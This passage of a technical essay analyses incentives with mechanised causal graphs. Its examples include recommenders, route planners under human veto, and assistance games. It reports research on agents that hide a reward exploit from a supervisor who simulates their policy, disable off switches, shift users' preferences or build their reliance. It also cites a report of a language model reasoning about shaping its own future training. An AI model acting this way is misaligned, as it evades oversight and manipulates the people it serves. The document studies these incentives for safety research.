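Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows run into the mechanism of any non-decision variable. This example violates that condition because U is not a decision and an arrow runs into its mechanism, Ũ. They consider the condition reasonable in many settings, since modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent.

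The discovery algorithms don't remove the problem. Nothing depends on U, so Ũ still responds to H̃<sub>2</sub> after the experimenter has cut off U's effects. The arrow between them is therefore not terminal, and Algorithm 2 produces the same game graph with or without that arrow, so Algorithm 3 cannot restore it. A game graph can therefore identify the decision and the utility correctly and still be misleading about incentives.

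In some versions of the formalism, a modeller cannot draw the arrow. Hammond and colleagues add arrows between mechanisms only if the arrows point to decision rules, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) does the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest extending incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms but leave this to future work. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also suggests, as a possible next step, using mechanised graphs to analyse the incentives of agents that follow different decision theories.

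Two other diagrams, neither from Kenton and colleagues' paper, make the influence easier to see. One treats the user model as a second agent scored on its accuracy, like the critic that advised the actor. The arrow from H̃<sub>2</sub> then runs into a decision rule, which the condition allows, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive does not cover two agents. The other leaves out the user model and makes actual clicks the utility, which restores the path from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, and with it the possible incentive. This simplification is fair if the predictions are accurate and the engineers refit the model after every change.

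### Advice learned from people who followed it

The same problem can arise when a program only makes predictions and a person chooses, although this case is not in the paper. Suppose someone asks a program how much they would read of each of two news sources after a month's subscription, and subscribes to the one with the higher prediction. The program learned from earlier subscribers who followed its advice. It predicts that the person would read 60 per cent of the articles in an extreme source and 40 per cent of those in a moderate one.

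Both predictions may be accurate. The person chooses the extreme source, develops a taste for it and reads as much as the program predicted. If people become harder to sway, the retrained program predicts 30 per cent for the extreme source and the person chooses the moderate one. So the pair's choice depends on how reading changes people, even though the program is trained only for accuracy and the person may not realise that the prediction assumes a change in their tastes.

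Testing the program's accuracy would not reveal this. An engineer would have to find out whether the advice had already changed the people in the records. One remedy is to separately predict how much the person would read with their present tastes, which here is 20 per cent of the extreme source and 40 per cent of the moderate one. That requires records of people reading single articles before a subscription has changed their tastes.

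### Path-specific objectives

Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably intended a different way of predicting clicks, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes in more detail. Farquhar and colleagues first identify the delicate part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They then train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

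To do this, the designer chooses a default action and works out how the delicate part, Z, would develop after it. The agent's actual action then receives the utility it would have earned if Z had developed in that way. Up to a constant, the objective is

U<sub>π, Z<sub>ā</sub>, a</sub>

where a is the action under evaluation, ā is the default action and π is the policy for later actions. The agent cannot raise this score by changing Z, because its action has no effect on the version of Z used in the calculation.

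Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the objective treats the person as still standing there, the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

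They suggest three ways to estimate how Z would develop:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a trusted default policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to change.
- A fixed state keeps Z as it is now. Freezing a model of the user's preferences is an example.

The choice between a fixed state and a policy baseline can change what the recommender shows. In the running example, a fixed state gives extreme posts a score of 0.2, so the recommender shows moderate ones. If the designer instead uses a policy baseline of random posts, which would give half of users the taste for extreme content, extreme posts score 0.5 and the recommender shows them. If the news-literacy campaign cut that share to a quarter of users, the score would drop to 0.35 and the recommender would switch to moderate posts.

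With this policy baseline, Ũ still depends on H̃<sub>2</sub>, so the graph fails Kenton and colleagues' condition. Yet the recommender gains nothing by swaying the user, because its posts do not affect the baseline. An arrow into a non-decision mechanism therefore shows that the ordinary graph is not enough to determine whether there is an incentive to steer, but it does not prove that there is one.

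Path-specific objectives require a lot of knowledge. The designer has to draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state, and make an ethical choice about which parts of the world are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify the relevant effects beyond a single time step. A simulator can calculate them, but only as accurately as it represents people.

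The method also assumes that the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Suppose users with moderate opinions clicked on 50 per cent of extreme posts instead of 20 per cent. A recommender with a fixed-state objective would show extreme posts because they suit the original user, and two-thirds of users would still develop a taste for them. Farquhar and colleagues connect this to a problem that *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) identified. An agent may systematically influence a delicate state that is statistically related to the utility, even without an incentive to do so.

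### Experiments on preference shifts

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two.

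Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences instead. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle and made users behave less randomly at certain points on it, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards those points. Their "myopic" recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

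They also trained a neural network to predict users' preferences from records of what users had seen and chosen. They used 10,000 sequences of 10 interactions each and set aside 2,500 of the sequences for validation. Some recommenders trained only on this learned user model and never interacted with the simulated users.

The table gives average total engagement over 1,000 simulated sequences, measured by three sets of preferences: those the user developed, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommenders were trained on all three measures, weighted equally.

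| Recommender | Preferences developed | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned user model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
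| Reinforcement learning on the learned user model, penalised | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but what users ended up choosing had almost no value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat and produced much higher scores on the other two measures.

The fourth row supports Kenton and colleagues' argument. The recommender in that row trained only on a model fitted to past behaviour, yet it still moved users to choices that scored −1.24 by their original preferences. The match is inexact because this user model tracks changing preferences over several steps, while the 2021 proposal involves a single prediction of clicks. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, so the results do not show how often real recommenders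 do this.

Their penalty makes large shifts less worthwhile but leaves the incentive in place, because actual engagement still counts towards the reward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the shift directly. It caps both the total difference between a user's expected preferences under the recommender and those under a baseline policy, and the change in any one step. Unlike a path-specific objective, a cap also covers side effects, but it requires a good measure of the distance between preferences.

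Evidence from real users is less direct. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a one-week campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted video. In a sample of 200,000 users, split equally between treatment and control, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the treatment group.

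Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender, which learned from users' responses that they liked celebrity videos and related content. After the boost ended, for example, the share of games videos in recommendations was 3.89 per cent higher than in the control group. Users also played a larger proportion of the videos they received in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in tastes. The study shows how new behavioural data can change a recommender's policy. It does not test the arrow from H̃<sub>2</sub> to Ũ, because the campaign changed what users saw and not how they react to it.

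### The user as a chance node or a decision-maker

The diagrams so far treat H<sub>2</sub> as a chance variable, so the user's opinions respond to posts by a fixed rule. This limits the analysis to one agent and suits users who do not notice what the recommender is doing. Users who notice may change how they respond, which would make them agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

People seem to take a recommender's reliability into account. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants rated songs after seeing a system's cues about whether they would like them. One system was right 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The cues' effect on ratings depended on trust. With the unreliable system, participants' expected reward tended to rise after "dislike" cues and fall after "like" cues, much as the farmer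 did the opposite of a forecast that was usually wrong.

The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment are partly decision-makers too. They form beliefs about what the recommender will show next and choose new preferences that this content would satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Such users may accept a shift in their preferences because it makes the feed more enjoyable. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond strategically to a recommender in a social network and compares how different policies affect their opinions and utilities.

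The modeller can draw the user as a decision-maker by making H<sub>2</sub> a decision about how far to go along with the posts and adding a utility for the user. If users become wary when they learn that the recommender favours extreme posts, an arrow runs from D̃ to H̃<sub>2</sub>. This arrow and the earlier path form a loop in which the recommender's policy affects how users react, their reactions affect the predicted clicks, and the predictions affect the policy. The arrow into Ũ remains, so this drawing also fails the condition for reliable incentive analysis.

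The two drawings can also predict different behaviour. To extend the example further, suppose that the proportion of users who develop the taste for extreme posts falls steadily from two-thirds, if the recommender has rarely shown them, to one-sixth, if it always shows them. If the recommender always shows extreme posts, users become wary and predicted clicks fall to 0.3, so moderate posts do better. If it always shows moderate posts, users become less wary and extreme posts do better again. The two kinds of post do equally well only when one-third of users develop the taste, which happens when two-thirds of the posts are extreme. A modeller who drew the user as a chance node, using records from before users became wary, would have predicted that the recommender always shows extreme posts.

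## A person who can alter or refuse what the machine proposes

The recommender's users could react to posts but could not stop the recommender from showing them. Other executors can refuse what the machine proposes. For example, a delivery firm's dispatcher may refuse a road that a route planner proposes. The person then filters the machine's proposals before they affect the world.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes such filters with a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines a reward and the probability of each next state. The modified version adds a function, P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a veto, a damaged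 motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

### Planning around a veto

For a single trip, the graph is D → X → U, where D is the proposed route, X is what the truck does and U is the value of the trip, which is also the planner's score. X is a chance variable, and its mechanism, X̃, determines how the dispatcher responds to each proposal.

Suppose the fast route is worth 10 and the safe route 6. The dispatcher always accepts the safe route but vetoes a share v of fast proposals, and a vetoed trip is worth 0. (These numbers are not from the paper.) Proposing the fast route is then worth 10(1 − v) on average, which is more than 6 when v is below 40 per cent. For example, it is worth 7 when v is 30 per cent and 5 when v is 50 per cent.

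If an experimenter raises the veto rate from 30 to 50 per cent and retrains the planner, it will therefore switch to the safe route. This gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. The arrow is not terminal, because the planner stops responding to the veto rate if its score no longer depends on the trip.

The bank's counterfactual oracle also had an arrow from the person's mechanism to its own, but only because it was forecasting what people would do. The planner makes no forecasts, and its proposal affects its score only through what the dispatcher allows. The veto rate therefore matters only because it changes what each proposal achieves, so the arrow shows that the planner adapts its proposals to the dispatcher's vetoes.

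Avoiding overrides can be harmless, as when the planner proposes a safer road. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of doing it. With an adversarial policy incentive, the agent changes its proposal or policy to avoid triggering the override. With an adversarial state incentive, it steers towards situations where overrides constrain it less, perhaps by disabling an off switch. A planner that held back its fast proposals until a more lenient dispatcher came on duty would be acting on an adversarial state incentive.

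### Algorithms that ignore overrides

The 40 per cent threshold assumes that training finds the proposal with the highest actual reward. Some common learning algorithms do not.

Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. After each step, it updates the entry for the action that took place. When the truck takes the fast route, the entry for "fast" moves towards 10. When the dispatcher vetoes the trip, the 0 goes into the entry for "no trip" instead. The planner therefore keeps proposing the fast route even if the dispatcher vetoes it 90 per cent of the time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of a world without overrides if every action keeps occurring in every state. That condition would fail if the dispatcher vetoed every fast trip.

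Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates the value of the next state from the next action instead of the best available one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy proposes, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current proposal. Its equations sometimes have no solution, but it converges when they do. Evolution strategies test variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so they search for the best policy given the overrides.

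A second choice distinguishes the three kinds of behaviour. Suppose the planner first decides whether to keep a job or pass it to a contractor. Passing it on is worth 5 and needs no approval. If the planner keeps the job, the dispatcher vetoes 60 per cent of fast proposals.

| Learning method | First choice | Proposal if it keeps the job | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | Keep the job | Fast | 4 |
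| Empirical Sarsa | Use the contractor | Fast | 5 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Keep the job | Safe | 6 |

Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in a small simulated world. The agent could complete a task in simulation, for a reward of 0, or in reality, for a reward of 2. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw, with a penalty of 3.

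Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found a policy that completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, where the supervisor then let it proceed. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

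In two other environments, the agent could disable an off switch or drink whisky that made its later movements erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa does not adapt to such changes even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following. Earlier researchers had suggested that on-policy algorithms adapt and off-policy ones do not.

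### What the training records contain

A designer can change the result by recording the route that the planner proposed instead of what the truck did. Vetoes then lower the recorded value of "fast" to 10(1 − v), and Q-learning switches at 40 per cent too. This works only if the override depends on the proposed action, not on the policy as a whole.

The 2021 experiments used small worlds, but the same design choice arises in newer systems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study automatic filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy, and prove that both designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In both, many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action and so earn the same reward, which makes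 learning harder. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, but this gives the learner a reason to avoid corrections even when they do not affect the task.

Robot designers also choose how human takeovers enter training. *ForceRFT* (2026) leaves human-controlled steps out of the robot's value estimates and uses them as examples to imitate, so the robot's earlier actions get no credit for success after a takeover. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning system decides when to intervene and what to do instead, with human takeover as a backstop. Because that system learns alongside the robot's policy, a modeller should draw the override as another agent's decision rather than a chance variable. Both papers are about learning efficiently from corrections. To test whether a robot's policy anticipates corrections, an experimenter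 would still have to change the override rule and retrain.

### A decision rule drawn as an ordinary variable

Langlois and Everitt draw the policy as a decision node, with an arrow into it from the override function. Kenton and colleagues point out that a reader could mistake this arrow for an information link and conclude that the agent sees each override in advance. They correct the diagram by treating the policy (D̃) and the override function (X̃) as mechanism variables. The decision node then has an information link only from the state, and the arrow from X̃ to D̃ shows that the agent has adapted to the override function.

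The planner behaves differently under the two readings. If the dispatcher vetoes fast routes on 40 per cent of days and the planner can identify those days, it can propose the safe route on them and the fast route on the others, for an average of 8.4. A planner that has only the veto rate averages 6 whichever route it proposes.

Modeling the supervisor who simulates the policy requires extending Kenton and colleagues' diagram with another arrow. The supervisor decides whether to abort the real task based on the agent's decision rule for the simulation, so an arrow runs from that rule into the override's mechanism. The agent does only one of the two tasks in each episode, so the ordinary graph has no path from its action in simulation to its reward in reality. Yet evolution strategies learned to complete the simulated task properly to get that reward. The ordinary graph is misleading here,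 as with the recommender's user model, because an arrow runs into the mechanism of a chance variable.

### From free choice to rote execution

So far the dispatcher has followed a fixed rule, but the dispatcher could have a utility too. Say an approved fast trip is worth 10 minus the expected cost of accidents, which the planner's score ignores, and a veto is worth 0. If an experimenter raises that cost from 5 to 15, the dispatcher starts to veto fast trips. A terminal edge therefore runs from the dispatcher's utility to the dispatcher's decision, and the algorithms find two agents.

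Suppose the firm now reduces the dispatcher's discretion by submitting only a random share of fast proposals for approval and sending the other trucks out immediately.

| Share submitted for approval | Dispatcher's response to higher accident costs | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Vetoes every fast trip submitted | Switches to the safe route |
| Between 0 and 40% | Vetoes every fast trip submitted | Keeps proposing the fast route |
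| 0 | None | Keeps proposing the fast route |

The planner stops adapting to the dispatcher when the share of fast proposals the firm submits to the dispatcher falls to 40 per cent. The dispatcher remains an agent until the share reaches zero, when the dispatcher's choices have no effect and the terminal edge therefore disappears. An experimenter could miss the dispatcher much earlier. If the firm submits 1 per cent of fast proposals, the experimenter has to watch 299 fast proposals for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one veto.

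Whether the person is an agent depends on whether their decisions would change with the consequences, not on how often they veto. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71.24 per cent of a tool's recommendations. In the paper's own model, a person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise follows a fixed baseline policy. The discovery algorithms would classify this person as a chance variable even if θ were low, because neither θ nor the baseline changes with the consequences. A dispatcher who rejects one proposal in a hundred because of its consequences is an agent, while one who is free to refuse but approves everything out of habit is a chance variable, like the obedient farmer.

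Partial compliance can change what a machine should propose. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the usual course of action is worth 0.5 and a new one is worth 0.55 if the person follows every step. A person who takes the first new step and then returns to old habits does much worse. At 90 per cent compliance, recommending the new course is worth 0.455, and it beats the old one only if compliance exceeds 95 per cent.

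Engineers may therefore want an arrow from the person's mechanism to the machine's. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models the probability of each human action given the recommendation, and chooses recommendations according to the actions they are likely to produce. If a farmer always used 20 per cent less water than advised, such a program would recommend 50 litres to get 40. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies an adviser that takes into account that the person also consults an AI assistant. People seem to fall between free choice and rote execution. In a pension-choice experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that differences in the advice carried over substantially, but not completely, into participants' portfolios.

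The machine may also reduce the person's discretion. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models the share of behaviour that follows the advice as a quantity that the adviser's messages can raise. At 0 the adviser has no influence, and at 1 it is in effect a direct agent acting through the person. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises as the person relies more on the advice.

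In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. If the adviser sends the message at the start of a 15-round session, the later gains total 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session they total 0.102, which is more than the loss. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the adviser then has an adversarial state incentive, because it gains by moving the person into a state where they override it less.

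Resetting the relationship often enough removes this incentive, though reliance can still grow within a session. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on but may leave the incentive in place. These results are for an optimal adviser in a simple model where people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, which leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan.

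### How people assign cause and blame

Observers may assign responsibility differently from the algorithms. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to judge a fictional bank hack. In one of their five studies, a man named Henry Brown carries out the hack after an AI system gives him an instruction. Of the 160 participants in that study, 78 judged a version in which the AI tells Henry to make money by infiltrating accounts at a particular bank. The other 82 judged a version in which the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and hacking is his idea.

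The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 100. In the last row, a lower number means participants thought the losses depended more on that party.

| Judgement | Specific instruction: Henry | Specific instruction: AI | Vague instruction: Henry | Vague instruction: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the losses | 84.4 | 56.3 | 92.7 | 27.4 |
| Deserves blame | 87.1 | 57.3 | 93.9 | 25.9 |
| Could foresee the losses | 75.6 | 64.8 | 80.7 | 32.4 |
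| Losses likely without this party | 29.3 | 30.8 | 22.6 | 46.3 |

Making the instruction specific doubled the AI's causal rating but lowered Henry's by only 8 points. Part of the AI's increase may come from the wording, since the AI is called "rogue" only in the specific version. In another study, a human gave the specific instruction and the AI carried it out. Participants still rated the human as the greater cause, at 82.0 against 62.2. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has less autonomy than a human in the same role.

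The discovery algorithms make no such distinction between humans and machines. They also would not count Henry as less of an agent because his instructions were specific. He would still be an agent if he would have refused once the hack no longer paid, but the story does not include enough detail to tell whether he would have. Henry does more than follow instructions by rote in both versions, since he has to find the bank's security flaws himself when the instruction is specific and chooses to hack the bank himself when it is vague.

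The experiment measures judgements about responsibility, not objectives. Its question about what would have happened without each party comes closest to a causal test. But removing a party can only show that the outcome depends on it, not that it has an objective. A crop may fail without rain, for example, though rain has no objective. Agent discovery keeps both parties and changes what their actions achieve. In the story, the AI wants the money for its own political campaign. To test for objectives, an experimenter could make the stolen money useless to that campaign but still profitable for Henry, and see whether the AI's instructions or Henry's actions changed.

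## When predictor and person share a goal, or affect each other's payoff

The first assumption of Theorem 1 is that each agent has its own utility, which its own decisions can affect. Kenton and colleagues describe two games that break this assumption. In one, two agents have the same utility, and in the other, an agent can affect its utility only through another agent's decision rule. They believe that Algorithm 1 still draws the correct mechanised graph for both games, but that Algorithm 2 then labels and colours the graph incorrectly.

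### The assistance game

In an assistance game, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, θ, which the human knows but the robot has to infer from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect a single utility, U, which both try to maximise. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that the robot never sees the rewards, so when the game ends it may still not know how well it did.

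A program that recommends books can play a small version of this game (the example is not from either paper). On a given day, a reader wants either a comic novel or a serious one and types "light" or "deep". The program then recommends a novel of one kind. U is 1 if the novel is the kind the reader wanted and 0 if not, and the designers train the program to maximise U. If θ is the kind the reader wants, H is the request and A is the recommendation, the graph has the arrows θ → H → A → U and θ → U.

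Suppose an experimenter reverses the payoff, so that U is 1 only when the novel is the wrong kind. The retrained program swaps its recommendations if the reader's use of the two words stays fixed, and the reader swaps the words if the program's rule stays fixed. Terminal edges therefore run from Ũ to both decision rules. Because these edges connect the reader and the program, Algorithm 2 gives both the same colour and reports a single agent.

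### Whether "one agent" is a mistake

Kenton and colleagues call the single-agent result incorrect, because the true game has two agents. But Everitt, Kumar and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, "one agent" fairly describes a reader and a program that understand each other, because the reader gets the right novel whichever kind they want.

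The mechanised graph cannot be used to tell whether the two decisions belong to one agent or two. A reader with no program might write a one-word note in the morning and choose a novel in the evening, having forgotten what they wanted. The variables, arrows and utility would be the same as with the program, so Algorithm 1 would produce the same graph for one forgetful person as for a person with an adviser.

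The two descriptions give different predictions when an improvement requires both rules to change together. Suppose the reader wants a comic novel on 60 per cent of days. In one equilibrium, the reader always types "light" and the program always recommends a comic novel, so U averages 0.6. Typing "deep" would not help the reader, because the program would still recommend a comic novel. Changing only the program's response to "deep" would not help either, because the reader never types it. A single agent choosing both rules would make the words informative and raise U to 1. Subgame perfection does not exclude the worse equilibrium, because the best recommendation depends on how the reader uses the words and so cannot be worked out separately.

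Treating the predictor and the person as one agent is a clearer mistake when they share only part of their utility. Suppose a bookshop owns the program and trains it to maximise the reader's satisfaction plus the shop's income. The program can recommend a library copy or a new hardback, and the reader always follows the recommendation.

| | Library copy | New hardback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, which counts for both | 6 | 5 |
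| Cost, which counts only for the reader | 0 | −3 |
| Income, which counts only for the program | 0 | 3 |
| Reader's total | 6 | 2 |
| Program's total | 6 | 8 |
| Total for a single agent with all three utilities | 6 | 5 |

Satisfaction connects the two parties, so Algorithm 2 still uses one colour. Kenton and colleagues define an agent's utility as the sum of its utility variables. Under that definition, this agent would choose the library copy, but the program recommends the hardback.

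Experiments can reveal this mistake. If someone refunds the reader's costs, the program's recommendations stay the same, so no terminal edge runs from the cost mechanism to the program's rule. But the recommendation affects the cost, so a single agent that cared about cost would have that edge. Applying Algorithm 3 to the one-colour graph adds that edge, and the mismatch with the original mechanised graph shows that the colouring is wrong. When the two parties share their whole utility, Algorithm 3 reproduces the original graph.

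### Sufficient recall

Kenton and colleagues suggest using a condition called sufficient recall, taken from Milch and Koller (2008), to separate agents. A game graph has sufficient recall if, for every agent, the arrows among that agent's decision rules form no loops. Someone who remembers everything they knew and did earlier meets this condition. Their later rules affect which earlier choice is best, but they can choose well later without knowing the earlier rule, because they remember the choice it led to.

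The reader and the program form a loop because the best recommendation depends on how the reader uses the words, and the best word depends on how the program responds. A single agent making both choices would lack sufficient recall, so a revised colouring step could split the reader and the program into two agents.

The paper does not specify the revised step. One natural version would divide the decisions that share a colour into as few loop-free groups as possible. To test it, suppose the reader makes two requests and the program gives a recommendation after each. Both see everything that has happened so far, but only the reader knows θ, and all four decisions affect U. The s-reachability test then gives these results:

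| Pair of decisions | Do their rules form a loop? |
|---|---|
| First request and first recommendation | Yes |
| First request and second recommendation | Yes |
| Second request and second recommendation | Yes |
| Second request and first recommendation | No |
| The two requests | No |
| The two recommendations | No |

The first request cannot be in the same group as either recommendation. The only way to form two loop-free groups is therefore to put the requests in one and the recommendations in the other, which correctly separates the reader from the program.

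This version would still wrongly split the forgetful reader into two agents. It would also fail to separate the reader from a program that already knew θ, because the program would no longer need to interpret the requests and the loop would disappear. This second mistake matters less for predicting what happens, since the program would choose the right novel, as a single agent would. Kenton and colleagues leave the repair to future work, and no one appears to have done it since.

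### Satisfaction and ratings

In practice, designers would probably train the program on ratings, because they cannot observe satisfaction directly. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between assistance games, where the rewards depend directly on the human's preferences, and reward modelling, where human feedback trains a model that supplies the rewards, so the preferences affect the rewards only through that feedback.

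Suppose readers rate each novel after the first chapter. The program then learns to recommend novels with gripping openings, even if the endings disappoint. If the modeller draws rating and satisfaction as separate variables, the rating's terminal edge runs to the program's rule and the satisfaction's terminal edge runs to the reader's rule. Algorithm 2 then finds two agents without any repair. Before concluding that a program shares its user's goal, an engineer should therefore change how ratings depend on satisfaction, retrain the program and check whether it follows ratings or satisfaction.

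### A payoff that depends on the other party's rule

In Kenton and colleagues' other game, each agent's utility depends on what the other does, but one agent's decision has no path to its own utility. The following example has the same structure but is not from the paper. Each month, an advice service writes either a thorough report or a hasty one. The client decides whether to renew the contract before seeing that month's report. Renewing is worth 1 to the client if the report is thorough and −1 if it is hasty, and cancelling is worth 0. The service earns 1 if the client renews and 0 if not, whichever kind of report it writes.

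Let A be the report, H the client's decision and U<sub>A</sub> the service's utility. The graph has no path from A to U<sub>A</sub>, because the client decides without seeing the report. But the client knows from experience what the reports are usually like. The service's decision rule Ã therefore affects its utility through the client's decision rule H̃, along the path Ã → H̃ → H → U<sub>A</sub>.

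Subgame-perfect equilibrium does not account for this influence. With the client's rule held fixed, the service earns the same whichever report it writes, so either report is a best response. Requiring best responses in every subgame doesn't rule out either one, because no subgame begins after the report. If the service's fixed order of preference puts "hasty" first, it writes hasty reports, the client cancels and the service earns nothing.

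Now suppose the experimenter pays the service for cancellations instead of renewals and holds the client's rule fixed. The reports stay the same, so no arrow runs into Ã. Algorithm 2 labels A and U<sub>A</sub> as chance variables and identifies the client as the only agent.

A service that planned for the client's reaction would get the same label. It would normally write thorough reports to win renewals. But leave-one-out discovery holds the client's rule fixed, so better reports no longer win renewals, and the service has no reason to respond when its payments change. The table compares the possibilities.

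| How the service and client behave | Report | Client's decision | Service earns | Label for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service takes the client's rule as given | Hasty | Cancel | 0 | Chance |
| The service plans for the client's rule to change | Thorough | Renew | 1 | Chance |
| The client reads the report before deciding | Thorough | Renew | 1 | Decision |

In the last row, the report affects the decision directly, which creates the ordinary path A → H → U<sub>A</sub>. The label would be the same even if the client read only one report in a hundred before deciding, because a thorough report would still raise the chance of renewal. Drawing each month separately would also create an ordinary path, from one month's report to the next month's renewal.

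The hidden influence can harm the client. Suppose the service can also write obscure reports that only its own staff can interpret. Renewing is now worth −1 to the client, but cancelling is worth −2 because the client would lose the use of past reports. The client renews, and the service earns as much as it would from thorough reports. An engineer who relied on the game graph would see no agent with a reason to make the client dependent.

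Labelling A as a decision whenever such a path exists would not solve the problem, because the same rule would label rain as a decision in the farmer's case. The chance of rain affects the farmer's rule, which affects the crop, but rain has no objective. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend Algorithm 2 to these cases and which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

An experimenter could train the service once with payments for renewals and once with payments for cancellations, letting the client adapt each time. If the reports are thorough in the first run and hasty in the second, the service has learned to use its influence on the client's rule. The result will depend on the training method. Comparing individual reports while the client's habits stay the same favours neither kind, but trying each version of the service for a year and keeping the one with the most renewals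 favours thorough reports.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that a language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about a similar kind of influence, in which training might reinforce its current action and make similar actions more likely later. The model would be influencing its own future rule rather than a client's, and it seems to believe that the goals it is protecting are those its developers intended. Apollo Research, the safety lab that published the report, detected such reasoning in about one or two runs per thousand, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Misaligned!*.

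### Shared and joint objectives

An objective shown in a single colour may belong to each member of the pair as well as to the pair itself. The reader and the book program each pursue the reader's satisfaction, even when an experimenter fixes the other's rule. In the crop example, however, only the merged pair had profit as a goal.

A response that requires both parties to adapt may come from a joint objective or from one party's objective alone. The farmer, who shares an objective with the adviser, responds to profit only when the adviser can adapt too. A service that plans for its client's reaction likewise responds to its payments only when the client can adapt, but the objective is the service's alone.

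To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can change a payoff while holding one party's rule fixed at a time.

| Payoff that changes | Who responds while the other's rule is fixed | Whose objective it is |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's satisfaction | The reader and the book program | Each party's separately |
| The farm's profit | The crop adviser, to keep its ratings accurate | The merged pair's |
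| The service's payments | Neither | The service's, if its reports change once the client can adapt |

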